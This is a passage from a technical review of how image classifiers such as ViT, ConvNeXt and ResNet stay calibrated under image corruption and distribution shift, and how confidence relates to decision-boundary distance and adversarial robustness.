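| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiT R50x1 | 1.85% | 1.82% | 1.85% |
| BiT R101x3 | 2.72% | 3.11% | 2.36% |

Models pretrained on the three datasets also differed in how long they were pretrained, so the researchers trained more BiT models, varying either the number of images or the length of pretraining while holding the other constant. The number of images had no consistent effect. Longer pretraining made networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. In one pair of R101x3 models, classification error fell from 23.2 to 17.6 percent while ECE rose from 1.9 to 2.8 percent.

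Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture probably has a major influence on calibration. Self-attention can't be the whole reason, because MLP-Mixer doesn't use it and was also among the best calibrated families. They suggested that the assumptions about neighbouring pixels built into CNNs may contribute. But they did not train ViT and BiT with the same recipe, and their study predates ConvNeXt.

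Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling made ConvNeXt, a CNN, slightly better calibrated than ViT-B/16. Scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4 to 1.6 percent and ViT-B/16's from 3.8 to 2.1 percent. ConvNeXt was also 4.4 points more accurate. Minderer and colleagues found a lasting calibration advantage for ViT over ResNet-type CNNs, but there is no good evidence that it extends to all CNNs.

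Swin was an exception, since temperature scaling hardly improved its calibration. Hekler and colleagues suspect something in its design. A simpler possibility is that its calibration error varies with confidence, in which case no single temperature could correct it. Methods that adjust high and low confidence by different amounts worked better than temperature scaling for every network Hekler and colleagues tested on ImageNet.

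In other comparisons, Vishniakov and colleagues found supervised ConvNeXts better calibrated than DeiT III at all four sizes they compared, by 1.0 to 1.8 points, and Pinto and colleagues found ConvNeXt-B much better calibrated than Swin-B. Neither study used temperature scaling, which applies a single correction to each network and might remove most of these gaps.

The ranking can also change with the type of image. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT on four medical datasets: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesion photographs and retinal scans. On all four, the two CNNs were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. On ImageNet, however, ConvNeXt was much worse calibrated than ViT before temperature scaling.

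The researchers suggest that CNNs have an advantage in medical images because diagnosis often depends on small local patterns, but they did not test this explanation. The breast ultrasound set has only 780 images, so chance alone can produce a large ECE on its test images. The retinal set has 109,309 scans and provides much stronger evidence about calibration.

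## How does confidence change as images are corrupted?

Classifiers usually become less confident as images become more corrupted, but their accuracy falls faster, so they drift towards overconfidence. If a network starts out underconfident, this drift at first offsets its underconfidence, so its expected calibration error (ECE) can fall even while it makes more mistakes. In a 2025 study, ECE fell this way for three recent networks, and the evidence suggests that this offset is the main reason.

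Training does not ensure that a network's confidence falls when its accuracy does. In *TrustMix*, Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) point out that a network's uncertainty need not increase when its inputs differ from the training data. For example, a network can confidently classify a blurred photograph of a dog as a cat.

### The usual drift in ResNets

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) published the first large study of this drift, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and tested them on 80 corrupted versions of the test images (16 kinds of corruption at five severities) to see whether methods that improve calibration on clean images still work on corrupted ones.

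One of these methods was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. Another was dropout, which averages many predictions from one network, randomly switching off different parts of it for each prediction. The table shows how ECE varied across the 80 sets of corrupted images. For example, the plain ResNet-50 had an ECE below 5.7 percent on a quarter of the sets and above 16.4 percent on another quarter.

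| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain ResNet-50 | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling on clean images | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as corruption became more severe, for every method tested. The ensemble degraded least. Its larger total size was probably not the reason, because doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or heavy corruption on CIFAR-10.

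Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on clean images does not usually carry over to shifted images. Their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments used only ResNets, so they could not show whether calibration worsens less in transformers.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found the same pattern in pretrained networks for satellite images. Under simulated changes in conditions, networks that had performed almost equally on clean images became less accurate and less well calibrated, and their rankings changed.

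### ViT and MLP-Mixer drift more slowly

Minderer and colleagues tested their model families on the 15 main ImageNet-C corruptions. ECE generally rose with corruption severity, but more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families, both before and after temperature scaling on clean images.

The result after scaling is more informative because scaling removes most of the general overconfidence or underconfidence on clean images. A favourable starting point therefore can't explain why ECE then rose slowly. Self-attention can't be the only explanation, since MLP-Mixer doesn't use it. Pretraining on large labelled datasets is not enough by itself, since BiT, a CNN family, was also pretrained that way.

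Larger networks were also more robust to corruption. On clean images, the larger networks in most families had slightly higher ECEs than the smaller ones. On heavily corrupted images, the larger networks in most families had lower ECEs, especially after temperature scaling. In the top three families, the larger networks' accuracy also declined more slowly.

Part of the measured rise in ECE may come from binning. Corruption often pushes accuracy towards 50%, where random variation within bins inflates ECE most, by up to about two percentage points with Minderer and colleagues' bins. This could slightly exaggerate the advantage of networks that stay accurate, but it is far too small to explain the double-digit ECE of Ovadia and colleagues' ResNet-50.

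ECE and classification error were strongly correlated across corruptions. For some families, a simple power law fitted the relationship well:

$$\text{ECE} = a \cdot (\text{classification error})^k$$

Here $a$ and $k$ are constants fitted to each family. Minderer and colleagues expect some correlation, because random noise in a network's predictions raises both classification error and calibration error. The fitted curves still differed between families, so two networks with the same error rate on corrupted images could have different ECEs.

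They also found that the networks that best combined accuracy and calibration on ImageNet still did so on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Their 2021 study compared families of networks, while Ovadia and colleagues' 2019 study compared methods for improving the calibration of a ResNet, which may explain why the results seem to conflict.

Calibration can also look more or less stable depending on the measure. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) made 1,000 ImageNet images up to 50 percent darker or brighter and computed two alternatives to ECE for a ResNet and a ViT. The first depends only on which labels occur when a network makes a given prediction. On this measure, ViT was better calibrated at every brightness, and neither network's error changed much. The second is also sensitive to how often each prediction occurs, and which network did better on it varied with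 brightness. Brightness changes are a mild corruption for most networks, so this test doesn't show what happens under heavy noise or blur.

### When ECE falls as images get worse

Hekler and colleagues tested six networks on all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions. As severity increased, accuracy fell for all six. ECE followed the usual pattern and rose for ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin, but it fell for ConvNeXt-B, BEiT-B/16 and EVA-S/14. Each group contains one CNN and two transformers, so architecture type alone does not determine whether ECE rises or falls.

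The same split appeared on photographs without artificial corruption:

| Test images | ResNet-50, ViT, Swin | ConvNeXt, BEiT, EVA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-C, rising severity | ECE rises | ECE falls |
| ImageNetV2, compared with ImageNet | ECE rises by 1.6 to 5.1 points | ECE falls by 2.2 to 3.7 points |
| ImageNet-A, compared with ImageNet | ECE rises sharply | ECE roughly stable, slightly lower for ConvNeXt |

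ImageNet-A is an unfair test for ResNet-50 because its creators chose photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong. This selection does not explain the poor results of ViT and Swin.

In reliability diagrams, the older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident. The newer networks started out underconfident and moved towards calibration or slight overconfidence, though ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shifts. All six therefore moved towards overconfidence, and Hekler and colleagues attribute the falling ECE to this change, which partly offset the newer networks' initial underconfidence.

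The arithmetic is simple. Let $g_s$ be the sECE, accuracy minus average confidence, at severity $s$, with severity 0 for clean images. Let the drift $d_s$ be the amount by which accuracy has fallen further than confidence:

$$d_s = (\text{accuracy}_0 - \text{accuracy}_s) - (\text{confidence}_0 - \text{confidence}_s)$$

$$g_s = g_0 - d_s$$

If all the bins err in the same direction, ECE is the absolute value of $g_s$. Suppose that network A starts out nine points underconfident. Network B makes the same predictions but is always 12 points more confident, so it starts out three points overconfident. Network C also makes the same predictions but is perfectly calibrated on clean images. All the numbers in this table are invented:

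| Severity | Accuracy of all three | Confidence of A | ECE of A | ECE of B | ECE of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (clean) | 86% | 77% | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 73% | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 70% | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 69% | 66% | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 60% | 60% | 0 | 12 | 9 |
| 5 | 48% | 52% | 4 | 16 | 13 |

A's accuracy falls by 38 points, yet its ECE is lower at every severity than on clean images. B's ECE rises from 3 to 16. Both networks have the same drift, which reaches 13 points at severity 5. They differ only in their calibration on clean images, and A adjusts its confidence to image damage no better than B does.

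A's ECE is lowest when the drift equals the initial nine points of underconfidence. It then rises, and would exceed its value on clean images once the drift passed 18 points. In a real network, the minimum would not normally be zero, because some bins would be overconfident and others underconfident.

The formula also links calibration to robustness. If confidence doesn't rise under corruption, the drift can't be larger than the loss of accuracy. A network that loses ten points of accuracy can then drift by at most ten points, so a more robust network has less room to become overconfident.

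### Better calibration or a convenient starting point?

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that ECE fell as corruption became more severe in the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family, which is strongly underconfident. They warned that such networks are not better calibrated in general, because they are biased towards a high level of distribution shift and do worse on images with little or no corruption. After temperature scaling on clean images, the family's ECE rose with severity, as it did for the other models.

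In a more direct test, researchers trained EfficientNet-B4 with different amounts of label smoothing, which lowers confidence, and tested each version on ImageNet-C. Before temperature scaling, the amount of smoothing that gave the lowest ECE depended on the severity of the corruption. After scaling, the version without label smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. Label smoothing had calibrated the network for one level of corruption without making its confidence follow accuracy more closely.

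The same trade-off appears outside ImageNet-C. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, including animal photographs, mammograms and chest X-rays. They tested the classifiers on realistic changes, such as images from a different scanner or location. Among training methods, label smoothing combined with a penalty on confident predictions gave the best calibration on shifted images before any rescaling. But better calibration on shifted images often came with worse calibration on ordinary ones, as one would expect if these methods mainly lower confidence on both.

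Ziomek and colleagues report the newest ImageNet figures, for a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-152 from torchvision, PyTorch's library of image models. They fitted the temperature on half of the validation images and tested on the other half. For the corrupted test, they applied one randomly chosen corruption at severity 5 to each image.

| Network | Clean ECE | Severity 5 ECE | Clean ECE after scaling | Severity 5 ECE after scaling |
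| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 10.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 18.3% |

Without temperature scaling, both networks had lower ECEs on severely corrupted images than on clean ones. They were almost certainly underconfident to begin with, because a temperature fitted on clean images made their calibration much worse at severity 5. If they had been overconfident, the fitted temperature would have lowered their confidence, which normally improves calibration on corrupted images. ResNet-152 dates from 2015, so falling ECE is not unique to recent architectures. Its falling ECE may be due to its weights, but the paper does not specify which version it used.

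At severity 5, the ECEs of ResNet-152 and ViT differ by only 1.2 points before scaling, but after scaling ResNet-152's is 8.2 points higher. This fits the slower drift that Minderer and colleagues found in ViT. However, this compares only two checkpoints, and differences in training as well as architecture may contribute to the gap.

Cancellation therefore better explains the falling ECEs that Hekler and colleagues report, and their ImageNetV2 figures also support it. If the errors in each network's bins mostly have the same sign and keep it under the shift, ECE changes by about the size of the drift. On that assumption, the drift was 1.6 to 5.1 points in the older networks and 2.2 to 3.7 points in the newer ones. These ranges overlap, so on this mild shift the two groups may differ mainly in their starting points.

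Temperature scaling fitted on clean images raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at severity 4 and 3.4 points at severity 5, compared with no scaling. It removed EVA's initial underconfidence, which had offset the drift toward overconfidence under corruption.

Under more severe shifts, cancellation between initial underconfidence and a drift towards overconfidence may not fully explain the newer networks' calibration. Hekler and colleagues report that confidence moved only slightly towards overconfidence in the newer networks and considerably more in the older ones. ConvNeXt started with an ECE of 9.4 percent and stayed underconfident under severe corruption, so its average drift was probably less than about nine percentage points. On ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, the newer networks also had lower ECEs than the older ones after recalibration on clean images. Their initial underconfidence can't easily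 explain this difference, since recalibration had largely removed it.

A real improvement in calibration is plausible. Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated on both ordinary and shifted images than classifiers trained from scratch. The newer networks in the 2025 ImageNet study were also more accurate than the older ones. If they keep more of that accuracy under corruption, the gap between confidence and accuracy has less room to grow. The study did not separate this effect from any improvement in how confidence responds to corrupted images.

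The falling ECE and the smaller drift are not fixed properties of the architectures. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and applied 15 kinds of corruption at five severities. ECE rose along with classification error for all four models, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT's ECE rose the least, while ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE overall. The researchers conclude that the unusual behaviour on ImageNet came from training, particularly pretraining on large numbers of similar images. Fine-tuning might also have removed the initial underconfidence, which would be enough to restore the usual rise in ECE.

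Swin is a second example. In the 2025 study, ECE rose on ImageNetV2 for a Swin trained only on ImageNet, whereas Pinto and colleagues had found that it fell for a Swin-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The two networks are different versions of Swin, but both use attention in windows, and knowing that Swin is an older architecture would not have been enough to predict both results.

Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt for uses that need reliable confidence, partly because of its behaviour under distribution shift. Its high accuracy and apparently small drift support that choice, but its falling ECE does not, because much of the fall comes from underconfidence on clean images, where the error is more than nine points. That underconfidence might help if every image were known to be badly corrupted, but on a mixture of clean and corrupted images the same confidence score would correspond to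 different accuracies.

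## Must a more robust classifier be more confident?

A more robust classifier need not be more confident. Temperature scaling can make a classifier much less confident without changing its answer on any image, clean or corrupted. Within a single network, low confidence tends to mark images near a decision boundary, but this rule does not hold when comparing different networks, as in the puzzle about transformers.

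Two classes are equally probable at a decision boundary, so Kim and colleagues expect an image with low confidence to lie near one and its predicted class to be easy to flip. As an image moves from the boundary into one class's region, confidence in that class rises, at least at first. They cite earlier work that found this pattern in fully connected networks, LeNet and other CNNs, and point out that nobody had checked it for transformers.

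### Confidence and distance in a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, the intuition is exactly right. The classifier computes a score $s = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$ from the image $\mathbf{x}$, using a list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$. It picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative, with confidence $p = 1/(1+e^{-|s|})$. The boundary is where the score is zero. The quickest way to get there is to move the image along the direction of $\mathbf{w}$, which changes the score by $\|\mathbf{w}\|$, the length or norm of $\mathbf{w}$, per unit of distance. The distance to the boundary is therefore the score divided by the weight norm:

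$$d = \frac{|s|}{\|\mathbf{w}\|} = \frac{1}{\|\mathbf{w}\|}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A linear classifier has the same weight norm $\|\mathbf{w}\|$ for every image, so the images it classifies less confidently are always closer to its decision boundary. Two classifiers can have different weight norms, so images may be farther from the boundary of the less confident one.

Suppose an image has a score of 2 and the weight norm is 1, so the confidence is 0.88 and the distance is 2. Dividing all scores by a temperature of 4 lowers the score to 0.5 and the confidence to 0.62, but it also shrinks the weight norm to 0.25, so the distance is still 2.

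A deep network's confidence can also change without changing its robustness. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, so the decision boundaries and accuracy on ImageNet-C stay the same. With 1,000 classes, a suitable temperature can put average confidence anywhere between just above 0.1 percent and nearly 100 percent.

However, temperature can change how robust a network looks in a test. Many adversarial attacks follow the gradient of the loss, and extreme confidence can leave them with almost no gradient to follow. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports this problem in text classifiers. Ordinary temperature scaling removed much of the apparent robustness of extremely overconfident models, but for an extremely underconfident model, the attacker had to choose the temperature specifically to help the attack. Common corruptions do not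 depend on the classifier's gradients, so ImageNet-C accuracy does not have this weakness.

The linear case also shows why distance to the boundary may predict resistance to some corruptions better than others. Only the part of a disturbance that points along $\mathbf{w}$ changes the score. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of the 150,528 pixel values in a 224 by 224 colour image moves the image about 39 in total, but typically only about 0.1 towards or away from the boundary. Fog or blur changes pixels in a coordinated way, so its effect depends on how closely the change lines up with $\mathbf{w}$ as well as on the distance to the boundary.

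### A thousand classes and a curved boundary

With many classes, low confidence no longer guarantees a small score margin, which is the difference between the two highest logits. Confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. For $K$ classes and a confidence $p$ above one half, the margin $\gamma$ can lie anywhere in this range:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \;\le\; \gamma \;\le\; \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln(K-1)$$

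For a given confidence, the margin is smallest when a single rival class gets all the remaining probability and largest when all the rivals share it equally. The difference between these extremes is $\ln(K-1)$, which is 6.9 for ImageNet. An image with a confidence of 0.5 and the rest spread evenly over 999 classes has a margin of 6.9, while an image with a confidence of 0.88 and a single rival has a margin of 2. If moving the same distance changes the scores equally for both images, the less confident image is more than three times as far from the boundary.

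Deep networks add a further complication, because their scores can change quickly around one image and slowly around another. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first formal guarantees for individual images, in the form of a minimum change needed to flip the decision. Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, proves a simple bound of this kind. Suppose that, within a radius $r$ of a correctly classified image, the gap between the correct class's score and any rival's changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. This $L$ is called a local Lipschitz constant. The prediction then cannot change under any disturbance $\delta$ with

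$$\|\delta\| < \min\left(r,\ \frac{\gamma}{L}\right).$$

A disturbance of length $\|\delta\|$ can reduce the gap between the correct class and any rival by at most $L\|\delta\|$. Every gap is at least $\gamma$ to begin with, so the correct class stays ahead as long as $L\|\delta\| < \gamma$.

For a linear classifier with two classes, $L$ is the weight norm and the bound equals the true distance. Temperature scaling divides $\gamma$ and $L$ by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. A network can therefore have small margins and still be robust, provided its scores change slowly enough.

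The bound gives only a minimum safe distance. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that limiting how fast scores change does not ensure that images with larger margins lie farther from the boundary. For example, under a limit of $L = 1$, two images with margins of 1 and 0.5 could lie at distances of 1 and 3 from the boundary, respectively, so the image with the larger margin would be closer.

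### Three claims that need separate evidence

Part of the intuition is that the images a network classifies less confidently lie closer to a decision boundary. Another part is that networks with higher average confidence are more robust. As the temperature example shows, the first could hold perfectly even if average confidence were unrelated to robustness across networks.

The intuition also relies on treating underconfidence as low confidence, but a model is underconfident when its average confidence is below its accuracy. A model with an average confidence of 80 percent is underconfident if it is right 84 percent of the time and overconfident if it is right 76 percent of the time. The intuition gives no reason to expect a difference in robustness between these two cases, because the average confidence is the same.

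Underconfident networks sometimes also have lower average confidence than overconfident ones. The underconfident ConvNeXt-B that Hekler and colleagues tested averaged about 77 percent confidence, compared with roughly 86 percent for their overconfident ViT-B/16. But the sign of the calibration error alone does not show which network is less confident. Kim and colleagues found transformers underconfident and therefore expected their decision boundaries to lie closer. That inference also requires comparing average confidence.

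### Within one network, the intuition mostly holds

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, tested the link between confidence and distance in three CNNs: a ResNet-29 on CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-101 on ImageNet. For each test image, they used an adversarial attack to estimate the smallest change that flips the prediction, then sorted the images by this distance into ten equal groups.

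Average confidence rose with distance on all three datasets, as the intuition predicts, and so did accuracy. Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, generally by the most for the images that were easiest to attack. These CNNs were therefore less confident near a boundary, but not by enough to match their lower accuracy there. On ImageNet, however, the easiest images to attack were relatively well calibrated.

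Ngnawé and colleagues studied 32 adversarially trained networks, meaning networks trained on images perturbed to fool them. They compared each image's score margin with its estimated distance to the decision boundary using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two quantities put all images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks. At a value of 0.75, the image with the larger margin is also farther from the boundary in about seven of every eight pairs.

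Three of the 32 networks were XCiT transformers, and their correlations between margin and distance were 0.71, 0.75 and 0.81. Self-attention therefore does not by itself remove this correlation. This is limited evidence about the transformers in Kim and colleagues' study, because those had ordinary training on ImageNet, while the XCiTs had adversarial training and classified the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

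Ngnawé and colleagues found no dependence between the strength of the correlation and overall adversarial robustness. Of the two networks with weak correlations, 0.28 and 0.43, the second was among the most robust on CIFAR-10, classifying 64 percent of images correctly under attack. Another CIFAR-10 network had a correlation of 0.75 but classified only 37 percent correctly under attack. The researchers suspect that the link holds where distances between inputs are roughly proportional to distances between the network's last internal features for those inputs.

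### Between networks, the more robust one can be less confident

Adversarial training provides a direct test of the intuition that more robust networks are more confident. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained checkpoints with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the more robust, adversarially trained networks were generally less confident, whether they were right or wrong.

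A plausible reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to give similar outputs for images that differ only slightly. Its scores must then change slowly as the image changes, which favours both a small $L$ and moderate margins. Lower accuracy on clean images probably contributes too, since training generally favours lower confidence in a network that makes more errors.

The comparison provides less evidence about calibration than the paper's title suggests. Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as average confidence on wrong answers, so a network can score lower simply by being less confident on all images. They also report a mean calibration error of 0.67 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and 0.19 for the adversarially trained ones. The first figure can't be the usual ECE, because the ECE of a network that is overconfident in every bin cannot exceed its error rate, and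 these networks are wrong far less than 67 percent of the time. The researchers themselves conclude that adversarially trained networks are not always better calibrated on clean images.

Four of the networks show especially clearly that confidence and robustness are separate. They came from two unusual designs, one that fixes the length of the features and weights in its last layer and one that combines three pretrained networks. Both designs had very low confidence with and without adversarial training. In these networks, the design set the level of confidence, much as a temperature would, and adversarial training changed the robustness.

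The comparison is about adversarial robustness, so it does not settle the question for noise and fog. The ordinary networks were at least as accurate as the robust ones under a second attack that makes random changes instead of following gradients. The paper is inconsistent about how well confidence predicts errors on common corruptions. One passage describes the robust networks' confidence as the better predictor, but the discussion describes both groups as equally good.

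The largest collection of networks supports only a conditional link between robustness and calibration. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) evaluated 11 vision transformers and 117,702 CNNs (39,234 small architectures, each trained on three datasets). They tested the link to robustness on none of the transformers and only on the 6,466 CNN architectures that differ in how their layers connect, because an existing dataset already held robustness results for those.

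Among the 1,000 most accurate architectures on CIFAR-10, ECE correlated strongly with every robustness measure, including accuracy under attack and on images with frost, snow, noise and blur. Among the top 4,000, most of these correlations disappeared, although ECE still correlated closely with accuracy under one strong gradient-based attack. Tao and colleagues conclude that robustness can be used as a proxy for calibration only among accurate networks.

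Even that conclusion may largely reflect accuracy, which also correlated strongly with ECE among the top 1,000. An architecture that suits the dataset would do well on accuracy, robustness and calibration even if robustness and calibration had no direct link. ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the correlations do not show whether the more robust networks were more or less confident. The ranking by ECE was also unstable, with almost no relation to the ranking after temperature scaling and little relation between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which the researchers describe as having the same images.

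### Boundary thickness

A classifier's confidence can rise steeply or gradually as an image moves away from a decision boundary. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* that a gradual rise is associated with robustness. They draw a line from an image to an adversarial version of it that the network assigns to another class, and track the difference between the two classes' probabilities along that line. The difference is zero at the boundary. Boundary thickness is the average length of the part of the line where the difference lies between two chosen levels, which are 0 and 0.75 in their main experiments.

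For the linear classifier, thickness with these levels is $\ln 7/\|\mathbf{w}\|$, or about 1.95 when the weight norm is 1, provided the line is long enough to reach both levels. Dividing the scores by 4 would raise the thickness to 7.8 without moving the boundary. A thicker boundary therefore means lower confidence at the same distance from the boundary. If thick boundaries accompany robustness, the more robust network should sometimes be less confident.

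The researchers trained several CNNs on CIFAR-10 in three ways: without weight decay, with the usual weight decay, and with mixup. Mixup gave the thickest boundaries and training without weight decay the thinnest. Accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C followed the same order in every network they tested.

They then added pure noise as an eleventh class and blended it with ordinary photographs during training. This further thickened the boundaries of a ResNet-18 and raised its accuracy on corrupted images from 78.5 to 83.6 percent, while clean accuracy fell from 96.0 to 94.4 percent. Some of that gain may come from training on noise, which is one of the corruption types in the test. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on corrupted images rose by only 1.2 points, and clean accuracy fell by 6.1 points.

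In a separate set of adversarially trained ResNet-18s, boundary thickness distinguished more robust from less robust networks, but average distance to the boundary did not. This is some evidence against explaining robustness by distance alone, although the researchers could only approximate the distance, by measuring it along the direction of an attack.

Boundary thickness is still unlikely to cause robustness, since raising the temperature thickens every boundary without correcting any errors. Mixup probably affects both thickness and robustness. It trains the network to change its probabilities gradually between two images and exposes it to many more inputs than the original photographs.

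### Training for larger margins and slower changes

If robustness depends on the ratio of margin to sensitivity, training could try to raise the margin and lower the sensitivity. Khazem's method, MaCS, adds two penalties to the usual training loss. The first applies whenever the correct class's logit exceeds the highest other logit by less than one. The second grows with the difference between the network's predictions for an image and for a slightly noisy and blurred copy.

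These are the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Focal loss, one of the methods compared, gives less weight to training images that the network classifies easily.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Average margin | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 63.4% | 20.0% | 2.31 | 24.6% | 3.4% |
| Focal loss | 62.9% | 20.9% | 1.89 | 12.9% | 3.2% |
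| Label smoothing | 65.4% | 22.3% | 2.15 | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Mixup | 66.3% | 23.2% | 2.52 | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| MaCS | 69.2% | 24.6% | 3.64 | 3.1% | 2.7% |

MaCS had the largest margin and the best accuracy on corrupted images, but margin alone did not determine robustness. Label smoothing and focal loss both gave smaller margins than standard training but higher accuracy on corrupted images.

For a ConvNeXt-T, Khazem also estimated sensitivity as the average change in the logits per unit of random noise. MaCS raised the margin from 2.31 to 3.64 and lowered the sensitivity from 4.87 to 3.52, so the ratio of margin to sensitivity rose from 0.47 to 1.03. A change of temperature could not have produced this result, because it would have moved the margin and the sensitivity in the same direction. However, the bound requires the worst-case sensitivity, and Khazem estimated only the average. The two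 margins are also identical to those the paper lists for the ResNet-50, which suggests that one set is mislabeled.

The gain in corruption robustness is less clear than it appears in the table. MaCS improved the ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 5.8 points and its accuracy on corrupted images by 4.6, so the gap between the two grew slightly, although the model kept a larger share of its clean accuracy (36 percent instead of 32). The training also used noise and blur, which are in the test. On the weather and digital corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, which were not used in training, the average gain was 1.1 points. Khazem also trained a ViT and a Swin, but reports corruption results only for CNNs.

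Most of the improvement in calibration is possible without changing robustness. Temperature scaling alone reduces the standard network's ECE from 24.6 to 3.4 percent, while its accuracy on corrupted images stays at 20.0 percent. That ECE is close to the 2.7 percent that MaCS reaches with temperature scaling.

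## Does a curved representation space explain robustness with low confidence?

Curvature explains at most part of the combination of robustness and low confidence. The experiments by Kim and colleagues help explain why it is hard to fool ViT and Swin with simple gradient-based attacks, but not why these networks keep so much of their accuracy on noisy or foggy images. They also don't establish that curvature causes the low confidence.

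Kim and colleagues found that two convolutional networks were overconfident on ImageNet and two transformers were underconfident. In the final version of their paper, published in March 2024, the signed calibration error (accuracy minus average confidence) is −4.09 percent for ResNet-50 and −2.84 percent for MobileNetV2, but +4.59 percent for ViT-B/16 and +6.19 percent for Swin-T. ResNet-50 is usually about 76 percent accurate and Swin-T about 81 percent, so their average confidence must have been roughly 80 and 75 percent, which means Swin-T was less confident in absolute terms as well as relative to its accuracy. The pattern is weaker for some larger transformers. In an earlier version of the paper, ViT-L/16 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.93 percent but a signed error of only +0.92 percent, so its overconfident and underconfident predictions nearly cancelled out.

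Kim and colleagues moved each correctly classified image in one fixed direction until the predicted class changed. They had to move images farther to change the transformers' predictions than the convolutional networks' predictions. If low confidence meant a nearby decision boundary, images should instead have been easier to push across a boundary in Swin-T than in ResNet-50.

### Following an image through the network

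The direction comes from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard adversarial attack. For an image $\mathbf{x}$ with true class $y$, one works out for every pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the classifier's loss, and keeps only the signs:

$$\mathbf{d} = \text{sign}\left(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} J(\mathcal{C}(\mathbf{x}), y)\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the classifier and $J$ is the loss. Moving the image by $\epsilon\,\mathbf{d}$ changes every pixel value by $\epsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1.

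To see what this does inside the network, Kim and colleagues split a movement of $\epsilon = 0.05$ into $N = 50$ equal steps:

$$\mathbf{x}^{(n)} = \mathbf{x}^{(0)} + n\,\frac{\epsilon}{N}\,\mathbf{d}, \qquad n = 0, 1, \dots, N$$

Each step changes a pixel value by 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file with 256 levels. After every step they recorded the network's last internal features, $\mathbf{z}^{(n)}$. They then computed how the features had moved and how sharply that movement turned at the next step:

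$$\mathbf{d}_z^{(n)} = \mathbf{z}^{(n)} - \mathbf{z}^{(n-1)}, \qquad \theta^{(n)} = \arccos\left(\frac{\mathbf{d}_z^{(n)} \cdot \mathbf{d}_z^{(n+1)}}{\|\mathbf{d}_z^{(n)}\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_z^{(n+1)}\|}\right)$$

An angle of zero means that the features keep going straight ahead, and an angle of 180 degrees means that they turn back.

In ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, the features moved along a nearly straight line. In ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, they turned sharply during the early steps and then moved nearly straight. Kim and colleagues use "curved representation space" to mean this early turning. The earlier version of the paper shows the same contrast between ResNet-50 and Swin-T for random directions and for directions perpendicular to the FGSM direction, so the turning is not specific to attacks.

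### Two groups of images

Kim and colleagues also measured how far the features were from their starting point when the predicted class changed. For Swin-T, these distances formed two clusters, one close to zero and one around 10. The distances for ViT-B/16 also formed two clusters, but on a different scale.

The first turning angle, $\theta^{(1)}$, was small for images in the near cluster and large for those in the far cluster. Kim and colleagues used this angle as their measure of curvature because it correlated with the total turning along the path (0.74 for Swin-T and 0.90 for ResNet-50).

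They then attacked the correctly classified images with an iterative version of FGSM, which takes ten small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. The attack could change pixel values by at most 0.001 or 0.002. Images with a large first angle kept their correct class more often, and these images made the transformers more accurate overall than the CNNs under attack. Kim and colleagues conclude that the features of such images reach the boundary late because they travel along a curve.

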